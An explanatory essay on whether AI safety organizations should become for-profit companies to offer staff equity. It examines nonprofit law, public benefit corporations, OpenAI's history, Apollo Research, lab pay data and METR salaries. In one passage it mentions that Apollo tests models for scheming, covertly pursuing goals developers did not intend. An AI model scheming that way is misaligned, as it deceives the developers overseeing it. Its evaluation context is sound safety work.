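# Equity pay as a reason for AI safety organizations to become for-profit

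## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety organizations work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some study how AI models go wrong and publish the results. Some build software that monitors a running model or lets researchers look inside it. Others, called evaluators, test a laboratory's models from outside or review its claims about safety. Many of these organizations are nonprofits, and they recruit many of the same people as the frontier laboratories, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models.

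A for-profit laboratory can pay its researchers partly in equity, meaning ownership in the company, given as shares or options to buy shares. A nonprofit has no equity to give. Some people in the field conclude that a safety organization should be founded as a for-profit, or become one later, so that it can offer equity too.

### Why a nonprofit has no shares

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who control it, including its members, officers, directors and trustees. It must put the surplus back into its work. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the non-distribution constraint in "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980) and treated it as the defining feature of nonprofits. A share is a unit of ownership that carries a claim on a company's profits. A nonprofit can't offer such a claim, so it has no shareholders. According to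 *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025), nonprofit managers can receive only salaries, benefits and limited kinds of performance pay.

Hansmann also used a theory he called contract failure to explain why anyone would accept such a restriction. Nursing homes were one of his main examples. A frail patient often cannot judge the care or complain about it, and the bill may go to an insurer who never sees the home. The patient therefore has some reason to prefer a home without owners who profit from skimping on care. On this account, the rule that prevents equity pay also makes a nonprofit easier to trust where quality is hard to check. Hwang and Lund think the theory is only a partial explanation, since nonprofits also control companies that brew beer and sell furniture, products that customers can judge well for themselves.

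A middle option between nonprofit and for-profit is for a nonprofit to own or control a business that has shareholders, as foundations do at Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such a business can grant shares to its staff.

### What an equity grant consists of

Suppose a young safety company has 10 million shares. It hires a researcher and grants her options on 50,000 of them, or 0.5% of the company. Each option gives her the right to buy one share later at a price fixed now, called the strike price, which here is $1. Her options vest over four years, so she earns 12,500 each year. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 25,000 and loses the rest.

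In the third year the company sells 2.5 million new shares to investors. This brings the total to 12.5 million shares, so her 50,000 options now cover 0.4% of the company. The fall in her percentage is called dilution. It does not necessarily make her poorer, because the investors' money may make the whole company worth more.

She normally can't turn her options into cash until an exit, which is a sale of the company or a stock market listing that lets holders sell their shares. If a buyer pays $5 a share after her fourth year, she pays $50,000 to use her options, receives $250,000 and keeps $200,000 before tax. If the buyer pays 90 cents, her options are worthless. Some private companies also hold a tender offer, an organized sale in which staff may sell some of their shares before any exit. If this company had held one at $3 a share at the end of her third year, with a limit of 10,000 shares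 per person, she could have made $20,000 then, instead of the $40,000 the same shares would have made her at the $5 exit.

Dilution can be much harsher than this. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, failed to raise money from investors in late 2024 and ran short of cash. Two of its existing lenders offered new loans on terms that let them convert their old debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. The figures come from the law firm Cooley's account of the lawsuit that followed, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Conversion would have raised the two lenders' stake from about 25% of the company to about 85%. An employee with 0.5% would have been left with about 0.1%, and an option with a strike price above $2.25 would have had no value at the conversion price.

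### The public benefit corporation

MPower is a public benefit corporation (PBC), the for-profit form that AI companies with a stated mission usually choose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company's conduct affects and with a public benefit named in its charter. In other respects a PBC is an ordinary company, so it can issue shares and options.

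The duty to balance is hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue. Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report.

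MPower's other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the loans, and on July 29, 2026 a Delaware court dismissed the case. When control of an ordinary company changes hands, its directors must try to get shareholders the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not apply to a PBC, but left open whether courts might apply some modified form of close review. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, reads the decision as substantial protection for directors of mission-driven companies. The ruling gives a safety company's directors more freedom to turn down a rich buyer who would close the safety work, but it also gives staff who took part of their pay in shares less assurance that the directors will sell to the highest bidder.

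### The claim as Manifund states it

Manifund's essay *Don't default to nonprofit* states the case plainly. Carol N and Austin (2026) also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Manifund is itself a nonprofit that runs a donation platform and gets most of its income from a 5% fee.

Talent is the fourth of six reasons Carol N and Austin give for considering a for-profit form. They write that for-profits can offer equity packages and "have more latitude to pay market rates without scrutiny", which helps them hire the best people. The point about market rates concerns cash pay rather than equity, and the law limits what nonprofits may pay but still leaves them some room.

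A safety organization might have good reasons to become a company even if equity pay is a poor one, because the other five reasons do not depend on equity helping with hiring. Companies can grow faster by raising money from investors and reinvesting their revenue. Paying customers give quicker feedback than donors do. Companies do not have to wait for a small group of trusted grantmakers, and their culture favors shipping products. Successful founders can also fund the next generation of organizations by donating wealth from their shares. According to Carol N and Austin, Apollo Research and Elicit both began as nonprofits and spun off companies in order to scale.

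The essay gives no figures on researchers that nonprofits have lost or companies have attracted. Its only worked calculation shows that a donor who pays a 37% tax rate can give about 59% more when the gift is deductible. The authors think a somewhat better chance of growing tenfold outweighs this tax advantage. Manifund has an interest in the question because it helps run Surplus, an incubator that offers start-ups $100,000 in exchange for a SAFE, a contract that gives the investor shares at a later date.

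Ben Stewart, who works at the philanthropic organization Longview, replied on the forum in a personal capacity that people should consider companies but that the essay undersold nonprofits. He argued that philanthropic funding will probably grow, and nonprofit salaries with it, and pointed out that the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. But he conceded that very high pay in companies comes largely from equity, which he called "the harder hurdle". Both sides therefore agree that nonprofits are at a disadvantage on equity, but disagree about how much it matters.

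### Five premises

The argument that safety organizations should become companies because companies can offer equity has five premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Frontier laboratories pay much of their compensation in equity. Job offers, pay surveys and company filings can show how much. They should also show how often staff have been able to sell, because shares that nobody can sell are a weaker rival to a salary.
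2. Nonprofits cannot issue equity. The law settles this for the nonprofit itself. What remains open is how close a nonprofit can come with higher salaries, bonuses or a subsidiary that has shares.
3. The lack of equity costs safety organizations researchers they need. A pay gap alone does not prove this, since people may know about the gap and come anyway. Better evidence would be records of refused offers and resignations, with reasons, including reasons that have nothing to do with pay, such as access to a laboratory's models and computing power.
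4. A for-profit form lets safety organizations offer equity that wins those researchers. The best test would compare how many candidates accepted offers before and after an organization changed form, with salaries held roughly equal. The candidate is choosing between shares in a small safety company and shares in a frontier laboratory, so it also matters how she values each.
5. The gain in hiring exceeds the harm to independent judgment. This is the hardest to measure. One could check whether evaluators with a financial stake reach milder findings than evaluators without one when both test the same model, or look at professions with a longer record of the same problem, such as auditing.

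Hwang and Lund argue that a sense of purpose can substitute for stock-based pay, which is a reason to doubt that nonprofits lose much by not offering equity. Staff of a nonprofit know that no shareholder will profit from their effort, and rewards tied to performance can weaken the wish to do the work for its own sake. Among their evidence is a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which linked a clear purpose to better financial results. However, the study tracked stock performance, so it concerned firms with shareholders and shows at most that purpose helps alongside shares. Most of the argument is also about how hard people work once they have joined, not about which job offer a researcher accepts. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman, whom Hwang and Lund quote, comes closer to that decision when she suggests that committed employees may be easier to attract to a nonprofit.

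If she is right, becoming for-profit could change who applies as well as how many. Austin sees it as an advantage of high rewards that they could attract founders who do not fully share the movement's aims. Stewart agreed that these people are worth having, but had a "slight worry" that their values might drift and that they might make the wrong call when the stakes were high and their incentives conflicted.

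### Selling tools and judging laboratories

How serious that worry is depends on what the organization produces. Carol N and Austin list Goodfire and Gray Swan among the companies that sell safety tools and services to laboratories and other businesses. A customer who buys a monitoring tool can find out by using it whether it catches anything, and suffers the loss if it doesn't. The seller's interest in profit is therefore mostly compatible with the customer's interest in a working tool, and giving the seller's staff equity does little to change that.

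An evaluator's findings are worth having only if they might be unwelcome to the laboratory. Governments and the public rely on these findings, usually without paying for them or being able to repeat the tests, much like Hansmann's nursing-home patient. Some work falls in between, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A laboratory can buy red-teaming as a service, but the result judges the laboratory's own model.

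Companies grant options to managers partly so that managers will want what shareholders want. A researcher who holds options in an evaluator that depends on laboratories for revenue could lose money if a harsh report drives a customer away. She has a conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could bias her professional judgment, whether or not it does. Owning shares in the laboratory she is testing would be a second conflict. Two common remedies are divestment, which means selling or giving up the interest, and recusal, which means staying out of the decision, as the lenders' representatives on MPower's board did when the board voted on the loans. She could sell her shares in the laboratory or leave its models to a colleague. Neither remedy works well for options in her own employer, because recusal would pass the work to colleagues who also hold options, and divestment would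 mean giving up options the employer granted for her to keep.

Carol N and Austin make an exception for watchdogs of AI laboratories, which they write "probably shouldn't take money from AI labs". They also regard research for publication and public advocacy as better suited to nonprofits. Their warning is about who pays, which is separate from legal form. A nonprofit that lived on laboratories' fees would also have reason to go easy on them, while a company that sold its evaluations only to governments would have much less reason to. Equity also gives each staff member a personal stake in whatever the organization's revenue depends on.

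## What organizations said when they took a for-profit form

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it said publicly that it wanted to attract staff with equity. Apollo Research and Luthien, two AI safety organizations that became companies in 2026, also published their reasons, but neither mentioned staff equity or pay.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees would hold stakes while the nonprofit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019). It had decided to grow much faster than it first planned, and expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people". OpenAI said the new structure would let it "raise investment capital and attract employees with startup-like equity".

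OpenAI called the structure "capped-profit". It agreed in advance with each investor and employee on a maximum return, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship program, STVP, adds that people who joined earlier had higher caps, much as early employees of an ordinary start-up tend to get larger equity grants.

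OpenAI employees received their stakes as profit participation units (PPUs), which gave them a claim on the company's future profits rather than part ownership. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, citing the pay website levels.fyi, reports that OpenAI offered PPUs instead of options and restricted stock units (which convert to shares as they vest). Around 2023, the PPUs could reportedly grow to at most ten times their original value, and new hires had to wait two years before selling any. Employees whose units had reached that limit gained nothing from further growth, so the units gave them less reason to stay than uncapped shares would have.

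Outsiders had trouble learning the exact terms. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post collecting what OpenAI and the press had published about the caps, expresses uncertainty about how employee equity worked. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that former researcher Todor Markov claimed in an affidavit that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep equity they had already earned.

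OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control when it set up a for-profit partnership. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. This arrangement resembled those at Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. It shows that an organization can want equity for recruiting and still keep a nonprofit in charge, at least at the start.

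### Pay and recruitment in the court record

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the move away from the nonprofit. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In those emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the founders discuss equity from the beginning.

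In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed that a nonprofit should pay researchers a competitive salary and give them equity in Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investment firm he then ran. The equity could make researchers a lot of money, but the gain "would be uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. YC's value depended on many start-ups, so a researcher would not get richer by rushing to release an AI system. Musk agreed the same day, but by November he had doubts. He wrote that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

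OpenAI adopted a version of Altman's plan. By February 2016, members of the founding team received a salary of $275,000 and 0.25% of YC stock. New recruits received $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take in cash or as stock in YC or SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, assumed that nobody could sell the YC stock for eight years and discounted it by 20% for each year of waiting, which left about 17% of its eventual sale price. Stock that replaced a $125,000 bonus would therefore have to sell for about $750,000. Brockman noted that the larger number "sounds a lot more impressive" and that the stock was hard to value exactly.

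Altman testified in 2026 that he had donated $3.75 million to OpenAI at the start and then given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares of its own, but this let it pay people partly in shares. Few safety organizations could do the same, because they would need founders with valuable stock in other companies to give away.

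The emails also contain something close to the record of offers and refusals that would show whether a lack of equity costs an organization researchers. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers. Two months later Brockman listed what rivals were paying:

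- Facebook's AI laboratory had made Wojciech Zaremba, a member of the founding team, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year.
- Andrew Tulloch earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock that was still vesting. He was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut.
- Ian Goodfellow received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google. He had told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area.

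Brockman thought OpenAI might already have lost one undecided intern over pay. Candidates noticed that rivals paid more, but OpenAI still assembled its founding team while paying at least one member less than a quarter of the salary a rival had offered. Musk told Brockman to offer more and do "what it takes to get the top talent". At that point the founders treated pay as a problem they could solve with more money, without changing OpenAI's legal form.

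By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's co-founders had begun to discuss a for-profit. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the dispute, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organization was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He wanted to grow from 55 people in July 2017 to 120 in January 2019, and to increase the number of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. He wrote that both hiring and hardware would need large amounts of capital, and did not mention equity as a way to recruit. When OpenAI announced its partnership in March 2019, the partnership employed around 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had nearly doubled its staff in 20 months, mostly before it could advertise equity of its own, and had come fairly close to Sutskever's target.

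Testimony at the trial in the spring of 2026 was similar. According to Local News Matters, Brockman told the court that one idea in the fall of 2017 was a for-profit corporation that could attract investment and give employees a stake in its success. Altman emphasized computing power. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI's victory over top human players of the video game Dota 2 in 2017 convinced the founders that they needed far more of it. He and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, far less than they needed. When Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion, Altman replied that he did not believe he "could get $200 billion into a nonprofit".

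Both men were defending the for-profit company in court, and nobody has ruled on whether they were right to create it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reports on the case after the verdict.

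Some former employees describe OpenAI's recruitment differently. In a brief they tried to file in the case, they claimed that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit people who worried about AI safety. The Decoder reports their claim that some recruits turned down Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that the court refused the brief, partly because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then before the judge. Their account is therefore an untested allegation by people who opposed OpenAI's later plans. It is also compatible with the 2019 announcement. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so anyone who chose OpenAI over Anthropic joined after OpenAI had begun to offer staff equity. These recruits could have both equity and nonprofit oversight, so their choice can't show that they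 would have come without the equity.

OpenAI has since replaced the capped structure. In May 2025 Altman wrote that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). An earlier explanation of the plan, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, argued that ordinary shares would help it raise capital on conventional terms. After the change in October 2025, OpenAI's structure page, as copied on the Longterm Wiki, said the new arrangement would help it raise capital and also "attract and retain" talent. OpenAI had given the same two reasons six years earlier, in the same order.

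### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Until 2026 it worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lets a project operate under its legal status. Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and gave three reasons. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and that it would find this demand hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also said safety work needed to become much larger, which it thought a PBC could manage more easily. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

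Apollo raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, to pay for a new product team. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted, though Apollo did not publish the amount. The new company bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price an outside firm had assessed. Philanthropy will still pay for Apollo's governance work and part of its research. Apollo also reserved board seats for independent "mission directors".

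Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, made a longer case in a personal post on the same occasion, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He argues that some tools, such as monitors for AI agents, can make advanced AI safer and also turn a profit. Much of his case concerns capital. He expects an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture capitalists move faster than donors. He would not be surprised if computing became Apollo's largest expense within a few years. If it does, staff equity would not help Apollo meet its biggest financial need.

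Hobbhahn calls talent "a core blocker" when answering the objection that ordinary businesses will build safety products anyway if there is money in them. He replies that the people who understand the risks best mostly work at nonprofits and frontier companies, so a business that cared only about profit would struggle to build good products. This is an argument for safety researchers to found companies. It is not about Apollo's own recruitment, and he never claims that safety researchers need stock options to hire each other. He also thinks that theoretical research and most AI governance work are better placed in nonprofits. A nonprofit that studies theory may lose as many candidates to the AI labs as Apollo does, so if equity were his main reason, he would have grounds to recommend the for-profit form for theoretical research too.

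Luthien, a small organization with two founders, had more immediate reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up accelerator whose program in San Francisco ran from January to April 2026 and required a for-profit structure. It found grants too slow and was still waiting for the US tax authority to grant it tax-deductible status. It also wanted to release its products while programmers were quickly adopting AI coding agents. Its announcement does not give hiring as a reason, and it mentions shares only to explain that the founders' shares carry seven times the usual voting power so that they can keep control when investors come in.

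### Looking for a hiring motive that nobody stated

Public announcements are weak evidence of motives. When Musk and Altman drafted the opening of OpenAI's launch statement in December 2015, they admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" but did not mention the YC stock that Brockman had been offering recruits since November. An organization that depends on donors may also prefer to talk about its mission than about making its staff richer. Apollo's stated goal of greater scale could include hiring more people.

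Four kinds of evidence could point to such a motive, though each has other possible explanations. One is the option pool, the shares a company sets aside for staff. In the earlier example of a company with 10 million shares, a pool of 1 million would cover 20 grants the size of the researcher's.

| Evidence | What would suggest that equity was a motive | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
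| Job adverts before and after the change | The later adverts make much of options while salaries stay flat | Start-ups commonly offer options once they have shares |
| Size of the option pool | The pool is much larger than at similar start-ups | Investors asked for a large pool |
| Headcount | Hiring speeds up although the budget has barely grown | New investment pays for more staff |
| Previous employers of new staff | More recruits come from frontier laboratories, where they held shares | The organization opened an office nearby or began a new kind of work |

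Adverts and staff backgrounds are the most useful of these when read together. Suppose an organization hired nobody from frontier laboratories in its last two years as a nonprofit, kept its salaries level after the change, began to offer options and then hired five people from those laboratories. Equity would be a likely reason they joined, and they could confirm or deny it. If salaries had also doubled, nobody outside could tell whether the salaries or the options had mattered. The same comparison would work for Elicit, which spun off from the nonprofit Ought.

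The clearest public sign of Apollo Research's growth came in May 2026, four months after the announcement, when it reported that it had an office in San Francisco and was hiring for many roles, including some in monitoring and in the science of scheming. The investors had paid for the development of a monitoring product, so demand and new money are enough to explain at least part of the hiring. The new office brings Apollo closer to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who hold valuable shares, which would make options more useful in recruiting. It also brings Apollo closer to companies whose models it evaluates.

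Apollo's January announcement doesn't give its headcount, the size of its option pool or where its staff had worked before, so readers can't settle the question from it. Archived job adverts and staff's online career histories could fill in much of this. Private companies seldom publish the size of their option pool, but a candidate with an offer can ask how many shares the company has in total and how many it has reserved for staff. A funder can ask how many candidates turned Apollo down in the year before the change, and how many of them gave the lack of equity as the reason.

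## The pay gap, and how much of it a nonprofit can close with cash

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Careers* page lists "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", a pension match of up to 8% of salary, and 21 weeks of parental leave. The comparison with labs covers only base salary, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also receive equity, which on average is the larger part of their pay.

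### Cash and equity at the laboratories

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). That comes to about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts stock-based pay at 46.2% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 other technology companies. Employees also receive salaries, which CTech describes as high. In August 2025, according to CTech, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who leads its work on the dangers of its own models, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

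Anthropic had to publish its personnel costs when it prepared to list on the stock market. It spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people in its most recent quarter, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) estimates that $1.1 billion of this was stock. At that rate, Anthropic spends about $830,000 a year per employee on equity and $460,000 on everything else, including salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

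The equity figure is probably too low. Anthropic grants many staff restricted stock units (RSUs), but it did not count these as a cost before its listing because staff could not receive the shares until then. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that at the end of June the company still had $23.7 billion of RSU costs to record over the following years, or about $4.5 million per employee. Most of these units vest over four years.

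All these figures are averages over everyone from researchers to office staff, and a few very large grants can pull an average far above what most people get. The figures also count shares at their value when the company granted them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) values at $9.26 million on the date of the grant. At the listing price of $83 a share, they would be worth about $143 million. Few researchers have grants of that size, but any RSUs granted at the same share value would also be worth about fifteen times as much.

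A much larger figure, $44 million per employee, circulated when Anthropic listed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) calculated it by multiplying all outstanding options and RSUs by $83 and dividing by the number of staff. The figure measures accumulated wealth rather than yearly pay, and it doesn't account for the options' strike price or the RSUs' vesting conditions. It is also an average, and staff hold the shares unevenly. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff joined later, when the shares were already worth more. A researcher choosing between Anthropic and a nonprofit today should compare the nonprofit's salary with the grant in her own offer letter.

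Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet does not publish what DeepMind's researchers earn. The closest available figure is from 2016, when Google paid Ian Goodfellow $600,000 a year in stock.

### How easily staff can sell

Alphabet is publicly traded, so DeepMind staff can generally sell their shares soon after they vest. Until recently, selling was harder for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. This difference matters when a candidate compares an offer of shares with an offer of cash. In 2016, Greg Brockman steeply discounted Y Combinator stock because of an eight-year wait to sell it.

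OpenAI is still private, but in August 2026 it bought back $7 billion of shares from employees (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be public in 2027 (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). Sam Altman then ruled out 2026 in an interview, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November investors reportedly put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though The Rio Times found no confirmation from the company (2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion*). OpenAI's staff therefore hold shares that outsiders want to buy, but they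 can usually sell only when the company arranges it.

Anthropic's staff have more freedom to sell their shares. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that in early 2026 the company prepared a tender offer in which outside investors would buy shares from current and former employees with at least a year of service. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that by April shareholders had sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share, more than three times what those sellers received.

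Anthropic's staff still can't sell all their shares at once. They could sell 10% of their eligible shares on the first trading day, and they may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. After that, most must use a trading plan, a written agreement that sets the number of shares, the price and the date well before a sale. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that US rules require a wait of at least 30 days, and that Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that more blocks of insiders' shares become available well into 2027.

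The share price moves a lot in the meantime. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 in the first week and a record of $122.18 on December 3. A cautious candidate might still value an Anthropic share grant somewhat below its market price, but Brockman's deep discount would no longer make sense.

Anthropic's shares are now much closer to cash, which makes its offers harder for a nonprofit to beat. The offers are also easier to match in principle, because both sides can see what the shares are worth. A researcher who joins now gets her grant at a price that already reflects the company's success, so she has little reason to expect the fifteenfold gain of the 2025 grants.

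### METR's salaries

METR's posted pay for researchers appears to have risen very fast. An advert still online on its site in April 2025 gave a range of $158,000 to $276,000, and listings from mid-2026 give $286,000 to $503,000. Taken at face value, this is a rise of about 80% in little more than a year, though the rise looks smaller based on other adverts.

| Date of copy | Role | Posted range |
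|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| April 2025 | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000–$276,000 |
| April 2025 | Senior software engineer | $240,558–$318,138 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–$450,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–$450,000 |
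| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
| August 2026 | Member of technical staff, evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 |

The lowest range in the table comes from a METR advert that was probably already out of date when it was copied. In it, METR described some laboratory safety commitments from autumn 2023 as recent and put its technical team at about 12 people, whereas in its *Senior Software Engineer* advert, copied the same month, it mentioned a team of about 20. By May 2024, METR was already offering up to $365,000 for research scientists and up to $420,000 for research engineers. Compared with that range for engineers, the bottom has risen by 59% in two years and the top by 20%.

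The jobs also differ. METR wanted its research stream leads to have a record of outstanding research. By March 2026 it had merged its researcher roles into one, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert offered the same pay as the stream lead's. According to its *Member of Technical Staff* listing from June, METR was mainly hiring people to run and improve its tests, which calls for software engineering more than research science. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listing from August is specifically for that work. METR already paid engineers more than scientists in 2024, so part of the increase may reflect a shift toward hiring engineers.

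The ranges from December 2025 onward cover only base salary and come from job boards that copy METR's adverts, but they are consistent with one another. In June, METR said it was open to pay "much higher" than the stated range for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

METR's claim to match the laboratories on salary is believable, and most of what it cannot match is equity. The middle of its current salary range is $394,500, while Anthropic's average cost per employee, including benefits and payroll taxes but not stock, is about $460,000. The top of METR's range is about $50,000 below what OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness, a senior post, and more than 70% of the $700,000 base salary that Anthropic set for its chief executive in 2025.

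Not every safety nonprofit can pay METR's salaries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, reported in its 2024 end-of-year update that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Twenty people at the middle of METR's range would cost $7.9 million in salaries alone. For an organization of MIRI's size, affording such salaries may be a more urgent problem than having no shares to offer.

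### What US law allows

US tax law sets no fixed maximum on what a charity can pay its employees, but it requires the charity to justify what it pays.

Tax law bars a charity from paying its surplus to insiders, a rule known as the ban on private inurement. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its tax exemption. Reasonable pay for real work does not break it. Treasury regulations define reasonable compensation as what similar organizations, "whether taxable or tax-exempt", would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Salaries at companies therefore count as evidence of what is reasonable. The test applies to the whole package, including bonuses, benefits and deferred pay.

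Losing the exemption would be a drastic penalty for one inflated salary, so in 1996 Congress added a tax on "excess benefits". The tax applies to people with substantial influence over the charity, such as its chief executive, finance chief and voting board members, and to their close relatives. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $900,000 when $700,000 would be reasonable. She owes a tax of 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, and must also return the excess with interest. If she doesn't return it in time, she owes a further 200% of the excess, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the payment can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 for each transaction.

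A charity can protect itself in advance through what lawyers call the rebuttable presumption of reasonableness. The board, or a committee of it, has to take three steps:

1. Only members without a conflict of interest approve the pay, and they do so before the charity makes the payment.
2. They obtain and rely on evidence of what comparable organizations pay for comparable work.
3. They record their reasons at the time.

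If the charity has done all three, the tax authority must treat the pay as reasonable unless it can show that the evidence was poor. Acceptable evidence includes independent pay surveys and written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person. If Anthropic tried to recruit METR's director, METR's board could cite both the salary and the equity in the offer letter. Since Anthropic's listing, the board could value that equity from the market price. The tax authority might object that a company worth more than a trillion dollars is not similar to a small research nonprofit, and it is unclear whether that objection would succeed.

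Most researchers have no substantial influence over their employer, so the tax on excess benefits usually does not apply to them, though it can apply to someone who runs a large part of the organization. Everyone's pay must still be reasonable. Charities must also list, in a public annual return, the pay of their officers and of their five highest-paid other employees earning more than $100,000. This is some of the "scrutiny" that Carol and Austin had in mind in their Manifund essay. A board that pays a researcher $1 million may have a good legal case and still have to explain the figure to donors and journalists.

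Since 2018, nonprofits have owed a separate 21% tax on pay above $1 million to certain employees, even when the pay is reasonable. The tax originally covered each year's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among the top five in an earlier year. In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended the tax to all employees and former employees for tax years beginning after 2025. A nonprofit can still pay someone $1.4 million, but it now owes $84,000 in tax on that pay, whatever the employee's rank.

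### Bonuses, retention pay and deferred pay

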